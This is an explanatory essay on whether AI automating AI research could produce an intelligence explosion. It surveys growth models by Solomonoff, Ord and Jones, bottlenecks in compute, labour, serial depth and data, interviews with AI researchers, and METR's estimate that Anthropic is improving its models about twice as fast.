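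The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had reached a similar result decades earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which considered a loop that ran through hardware. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the halving time would drop to two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

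Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. In the first, *c* is the size of the computer science community, *x* is how much computing a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

dc/dt = R × x

In the second, the growth rate of *x* is proportional to *c*. Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and an *R* of 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. With *R* at 1, *c* becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending by 99% therefore makes the wait only about five times as long.

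In Jones's terms, Solomonoff assumed that researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1) and that ideas never got harder to find (β = 0). But the semiconductor industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Solomonoff didn't take the infinite result literally either, writing that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid and that "infinity is a bit high". He still thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

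### Why real loops come in steps

Jones's and Solomonoff's equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency went straight back into research. In practice, a lab has to finish building a better system before using it. Ord shows that this delay makes infinite growth much harder to reach, even in theory.

His simplified version of Solomonoff's model goes in steps. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

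2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because the generation time, the time for one turn of the loop, shrinks quickly enough. If it never fell below one month, the loop could turn at most 48 times in that period. Each turn brings a finite improvement, so the total improvement would also be finite.

The total time can grow without limit even if the length of each turn shrinks towards zero. Suppose the turns took 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. A million turns would take about 29 years, and there would be no date by which infinitely many had happened.

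Ord's theorem says that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

A feedback loop has a vertical asymptote only if its improvements add up without limit and its turns take a finite total time. Both conditions must hold. The improvements can get smaller, as long as their total has no limit. A loop that added 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to its capability would eventually pass any level, and it would have an asymptote if its turns also took 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. A loop whose capability grew enormously at every turn would have no asymptote if each turn took three months.

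This is why Ord looks at generation time rather than doubling time. Suppose a lab releases a new system every three months, and each system's efficiency is the square of the previous one's: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Efficiency doubles once between the first and second systems, then twice by the next release, then four times, then eight. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to three weeks, halving each time just as in Solomonoff's series. But efficiency is finite on every date, because the lab releases only four systems a year.

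Improving in steps also slows an explosion long before it would reach infinity. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months. If the AI workforce improved only once every three months, with the same λ and β, the 360-fold gain in efficiency would take about 27 months instead of 17. Labs could shorten the steps, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per step can get arbitrarily close to zero.

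### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote, where it would become infinite, although in the simplest equations it always reaches one. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would keep accelerating but would always stay finite. It would rise about 310-fold in the first year, compared with threefold at a steady 10% a month.

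In continuous equations, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as when dA/dt is proportional to *A* times its logarithm. With steps of a fixed length, it normally happens when doubling *A* more than doubles the next improvement. Ord therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form.

If each turn of the self-improvement loop improved AI by a similar proportion, progress might unfold in stages. At first, human research would drive exponential growth. As AI took over more of the work, each generation would take less time to produce, so the growth rate would climb and progress would be faster than exponential. Once generation times couldn't shrink any further, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential. It would finally level off as AI approached some limit, which could be the best possible use of the available chips or could come much earlier.

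### No natural scale for intelligence

These models need a number for *A*, and the choice of scale can determine whether growth counts as faster than exponential. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which a player with twice the score has twice the odds of beating a given opponent. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially. Ord sees no obvious reason to call either scale the natural one, and measuring intelligence in general raises the same problem.

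Software efficiency has a clearer scale, because software that needs half the computation for the same result is twice as efficient. This is one reason most estimates of r use it. However, a model based on efficiency describes a growing supply of AI labour rather than more intelligent AI. Chan and colleagues say the ideal measure would cover both cheaper and more capable AI, but that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

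An asymptote depends less on the choice of scale than acceleration does. If capability passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. But a few measures can reach infinity without a remarkable change in the AI. An AI that makes one mistake in 100 tasks has a 99% success rate. If it improves to one mistake in 10,000 tasks and then to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, while the success rate rises only to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, has a similar flaw. It could become infinite for an AI that was perfectly reliable on the test's tasks but still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

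Whether a loop has an asymptote also depends on its entire future course, so Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. A loop that is slowing down could speed up later if generation times fell, and one that is speeding up could reach a limit. He still counts estimates of r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would want to know how r has been changing, and how far and how fast generation times can fall.

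## What could hold the loop back?

An r above 1 means only that a growing AI workforce could keep up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Research also needs chips and time to run experiments, and data to learn from, and some of the work may still need people. A shortage of any of these could leave millions of AI researchers with little useful work to do.

### Chips for experiments

A lab with 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If it added 20 million AI researchers, the number Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could support, about 100 researchers would share each chip. In practice, even fewer chips would be available for experiments, because the AI researchers need chips to run on.

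How much limited compute would slow the loop depends on how far researchers can replace experiments with thinking. A lab with more researchers can design its experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small models. But it still has to test the remaining ideas, and those tests may take a lot of compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. When compute (*K*) and labour (*L*) have equal weight, the standard formula for research effort is:

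effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). The table shows how much research effort rises when a lab adds labour but no compute.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | just under 2 times | 2 times |

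With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the lab's research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. At a weight of 0.55, the threshold is about 1.8, and the only central estimate of r above that is the 1.89 for language models. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed human staff could set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

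Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they compared the lab's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became far cheaper over the period, and labs used so much more of it that wages took up a shrinking share of their research costs. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

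Counting experiments instead of raw compute reversed the result. This measure assumes that a useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the lab's largest training runs. If compute halves in price while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

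Neither estimate is strong evidence. If raw compute were the right unit, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The experiment count has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of experiments a lab can run, which is one of the two inputs they were trying to study. It also ties compute per employee so closely to training compute that little variation is left for prices to explain, which probably pushes σ towards zero.

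Even the one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. Both values of σ would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, though they could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

The dispute therefore depends on how much labs can learn from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that pretraining algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year in small models and 2.5 times in frontier models. If so, small models show less than half of the yearly progress, measured in doublings. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and that further research could improve the method. If a one-time improvement made experiments at a thousandth of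 full size reliable, a lab could run a thousand times as many, but it would later reach the same limit unless AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

A lab can also buy more chips. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies, and they cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This loop eases a compute bottleneck, but its speed is limited by manufacturing and construction, and shortages of power or capital could slow it.

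### Work that still needs people

If people still do 10% of the research at their old pace, the research as a whole can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If AI does its part ten times faster, the overall speed-up is only 5.3 times, because 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 and 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

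A tenfold limit on the speed-up would still allow an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, and the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. When the human share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this race between automation and bottlenecks across the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector helps research in others (for example, better chips help software research), and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

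The simulation leaves out bottlenecks. The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the simulation lets plentiful AI work on some tasks make up for scarce human work on others, as in the table's middle row. On the same assumption, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would produce explosive growth. If human tasks are bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

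Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how fast that would have to be within AI research. Tadepalli uses μ for the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks when AI technology improves by 1%. If AI does its share instantly and the number of human researchers stays fixed, progress accelerates only when r × μ is above 1. If r is 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency has to eliminate about 39% of the remaining human work for progress to accelerate. A 10% share would have to fall to 6.1% after the first doubling and 3.7% after the second. If r is 1.07, each doubling has to eliminate about 48%. Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow research.

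The software can have a similar bottleneck, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. If two necessary processes each take half the computation and AI can improve only one, even reducing that one's computation to zero would cut the total by only half. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new network architectures.

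### Time that more researchers cannot save

A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a lab has. Better algorithms could let a lab reproduce its latest model in six weeks after one doubling of training efficiency, and in less than six days after four. But any efficiency gain used to shorten the run can't also be used to train a better model. Labs can partly avoid this tradeoff by improving the same model after pretraining. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

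Experiments have a similar problem when each depends on the result of the one before. If a discovery takes six two-week experiments in sequence, it takes twelve weeks no matter how many researchers work on it. Trammell (2026) calls this serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips let a lab run more sequences at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each sequence.

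Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks standard growth models are wrong to assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. That assumption implies that technology could advance at any speed with enough researchers. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes. The same assumption is why Jones's equation implies an implausible 250-fold jump when AI takes over research.

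He proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets many researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once. Software for managing teams of AI agents is another. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers a project can use. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

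- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard models are right and r decides the outcome.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. His objection is to forecasting one, and especially its date, from r alone.

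People in large research communities already spend much of their time keeping up with each other. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers either advance knowledge or catch up on what others have found. In the model, progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. AIs doing research might do better, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which the square-root limit would apply again.

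Using identical copies of a model also has a drawback, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks labs could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but says they are much less diverse today.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a clear case of such duplication. Three agents were improving the same parser for the XML data format. An AI adviser had proposed different tasks for them, but the system withheld those proposals. All three agents wrote code for the same missing feature, and none improved the score. Agents in the two other runs without assignments overlapped in similar ways. The essay *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that in March 2026 an agent could find improvements to a leading algorithm worth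 about a week of a professional's work, but that running the agent twice would not yield two weeks' worth.

Better coordination helps, at least in small teams. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising four agents trying to speed up kernels. In all seven comparisons that produced working code, agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote kernels that took 2% to 27% less time to run than those written by agents working independently. Sharing results without roles was less reliable. With the weaker of two models, it made the final kernel slower on two of three tasks.

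*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measured how many ten-minute training trials a team of ten agents could finish. A team with specialised roles completed 18.15 trials an hour, about 80% of ten times a single agent's pace, and a team without roles reached 74%. These figures count only completed trials, and ten agents can complete many trials while learning much the same thing from each.

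Results from four or ten agents are weak evidence about how millions would perform. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents add little would show how far the work can run in parallel, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit moves.

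### Data and contact with the world

AI models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply of such text is growing slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data will be too scarce after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to show a model how to do something that no person can do.

Labs increasingly have models generate their own training data, which revives Salvaggio's worry that a closed loop degrades into noise. Each model could lose some of the variety in its predecessor's data and add its own mistakes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training models after pretraining, calls this worry outdated. Such degradation happens mainly when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Labs can avoid it by mixing in human data, using several models to generate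 text, and removing duplicates and poor examples. In mathematics and coding, a program can do much of the filtering by checking which attempts succeed.

Tests take longer in other fields. An agent that needs ten minutes to test a change to some code can do a thousand tests in a week, each building on the last. A biologist who has to wait two weeks for cells to grow in each test would need 38 years to do as many. Running many experiments at once helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) recounts a debate in which Nicolas Bustamante predicted rapid progress in every field with verifiable answers. Max Spero replied by distinguishing answers that a program can check from those that depend on physical experiments, which take as long as the physical process does, or on human preferences, which keep changing.

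AI research is mostly on the fast side of this divide, so a shortage of biological data would not stop AI from improving AI, though it would affect what else the improved AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at AI research, and probably at much of mathematics and coding, while its usefulness in medicine or management rose much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues add that the narrow gains might eventually spill over into broad capabilities.

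### Lambert's case against a fast takeoff

*Lossy self-improvement*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, makes the fullest argument that such frictions will prevail. Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI and expects changes big enough to destabilise society within a few years, but he denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff. He says that for a fast takeoff, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

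Part of his argument is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful to people. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, which a lab has to gain without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software that automatically searches for better network designs and settings. AutoML never changed how he worked.

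Later results weaken this argument somewhat. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study improved several benchmarks at once, although only in small models. OpenAI's researchers also say the company's coding agent helped find ideas for pretraining.

Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. AI can assign the tasks instead, as the adviser did in *Stateless Language Agents*, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem, especially since similar models propose similar solutions. This argument is the strongest part of his case because it fits both Trammell's theory and the experiments with small teams.

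He also points out that people decide how AI companies spend their money. Most of the improvements that agents make today cost less than $1 million a day to find, and he thinks a company is unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars on research entirely by itself. He says this slows progress only a little, but it keeps people involved.

Lambert supports his view that progress gets harder by quoting an argument that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". A study cited in the argument found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is decent evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it is of little use for judging a loop in which each improvement adds researchers, because a new patent doesn't create more inventors.

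The meaning of "linear" also depends on the scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points, so a straight line means exponential growth in efficiency. Even if Lambert is right that progress is linear, it could still be very rapid.

He expects AI to automate engineering first, by writing code and making better use of chips, and then routine research, such as choosing a model's settings and running small experiments. He sees no simple next step after that, because further acceleration would require either coordinating thousands of agents or discovering something as important as reasoning models. He thinks AI may make labs extremely good at refining known methods without helping them find the next one.

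### What AI researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like, what might hinder it, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks were. They often followed up by asking what evidence would change the person's mind.

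Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next.

In 16 interviews, people doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. They named compute as a limit in 11 and data in five. Some saw compute as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are hugely valuable,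 whereas models tend to learn what is typical. A researcher at a frontier company was more optimistic and argued that human time will stop being a major constraint once models can judge their own answers.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong. Neither group is neutral. People who believe research can be automated are more likely to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Among academics, one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

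The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. The researchers also used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories. The interviews took place before the advances of 2026, so some of the sceptics may since have changed their minds.

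## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were mostly predicting how AI would affect their work. The best public evidence so far of its actual effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR examine its records. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

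### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

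*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. For those models, METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public case rests largely on Anthropic's internal capability index.

### How a capability index is built

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Models may fail almost every question on a test one year and answer nearly all of them two years later, after which its scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks.

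The method resembles one that exam boards use. If two classes sit different papers but some pupils sit both, a statistician can put everyone on the same scale. For AI models, the basic formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to be scored on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks overlap enough.

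If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 95%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 23 percentage points to the score, but the third adds only 7. Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the score causes a large error in estimated capability. METR warns that scores on the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, are increasingly close to the top.

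The scores also show which models are better than others, but they only partly determine the spacing of the scale, such as whether the step from 130 to 140 is as big as the step from 160 to 170. Whoever builds the index has to assume something about how task difficulty is distributed. A different assumption can stretch the top of the scale, making recent progress look faster, or squeeze it, making that progress look slower.

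### The size of the speed-up

METR compared how fast the AECI rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024. It could use the date most Anthropic employees got access to each model to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

| What METR looked at | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
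| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence together | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about task difficulty, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

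METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It's also possible that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals.

Including the unreleased models changes the result. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026, with an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out, and says that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates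 with public ones and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph has fewer independent points than it seems to.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence that isn't public, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection with broader ability is uncertain. Still, the figure was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

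### AI's share of the credit

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause during 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert the 80% into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. This follows if the causes multiply, because AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, to the doubling, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15.

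AI seems to help mostly by making people faster. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tries far more ideas with AI. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Cotra's route from two to ten

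If AI has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute, so if capabilities are rising twice as fast, effective compute must be going through twice as many doublings a year.
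2. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Labour and compute for experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms, so research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). If AI adds only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software, which is 4 to 9 times.
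4. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the uplift is now around 10.

The second step depends on how much of past progress came from software. If it was two thirds, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, because ⅓ + 2.5 × ⅔ = 2, and if it was half, three times as fast. The table applies the second and third steps to other speed-ups in METR's range, assuming software supplied between half and two thirds of past progress.

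| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up needed in software | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

A modest uncertainty about the pace of progress therefore becomes a very large uncertainty about labour uplift. METR would not be surprised by anything from the top row to the bottom, although the top and bottom rows would apply only if AI caused all of the acceleration.

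These figures would be lower if we went by the account of Anthropic's progress from Kaplan, its chief science officer. In December, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. If software had supplied 90% of past progress, it would have to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the overall pace. That would take a labour uplift of about 4.5. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments depend on compute more than Cotra assumes, the necessary uplift would be higher.

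Cotra does not calculate the last step, but Jones's equation can be used to estimate it roughly. This estimate assumes that software efficiency normally triples every year, that the returns to research effort (r) are 1, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If software suddenly improves 2.5 times as fast, labour uplift has to be about 6 at first, 14 after three months and more than 30 after six. Under these assumptions, an uplift of 10 is possible only if AI has driven the faster pace for less than two months. If it has done so for most of 2026, the implied uplift is far larger than even Anthropic's staff have reported, so at least one assumption is probably too strict.

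One possible explanation is that progress became easier for a while. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which gave labs new gains that took relatively little effort to find. If so, researchers needed less extra labour than Cotra's last step suggests.

Without that step, the estimates agree fairly well. In April, Redwood Research estimated that multiplying researchers' labour by 4 would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Applied to METR's figures, that estimate implies that AI was multiplying their labour by a little under 4 in October, close to the bottom of the range in the table's second row.

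Even a labour uplift of 4 would be extraordinary. It would be worth more than giving every researcher a team of four, because teammates spend part of their time explaining things to each other.

### What the staff say

Cotra sees some support for the figure of 10 in informal polls at Anthropic. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and in October they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

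Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR ran a trial with open-source software developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. They had to guess because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

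Kwa says part of that result came from developers' inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic. The tools have also improved greatly since then, so the result is not evidence that AI still slows people down. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

METR later found that it could no longer run such a trial because developers were too reluctant to give up AI. A trial limited to willing developers would underestimate the effect, since the people who gain most from AI are likely to be the least willing to work without it. Engineers and researchers in a METR survey reported an uplift of about 2x, but that was again their own estimate. As AI becomes more useful, its benefit gets harder to measure in an experiment, so labs rely more on self-reports.

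Anthropic's polls have other weaknesses. In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

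In April, when staff were reporting a labour uplift of 4, Redwood Research estimated with low confidence that the real figure was about 1.55. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in October, the 12 they reported then would mean a real uplift of about 4.7. This correction is crude because the two polls asked different people different questions. But the result is close to the uplift that METR's estimate requires, and it suggests that the near match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 may be a coincidence.

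### What eight times as much code implies

Output can be measured without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Kwa argues that this implies a labour uplift of more than 2, even if AI helped only with coding.

In Kwa's simplest model, researchers used to split their time evenly between coding and other work. Output is the product of these two inputs, each raised to the power of its share of time. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

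This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work. One might expect a different σ to change the answer a lot, since a flood of code is worth little if researchers still need the same amount of thinking to make use of it. Surprisingly, the result barely moves:

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
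|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

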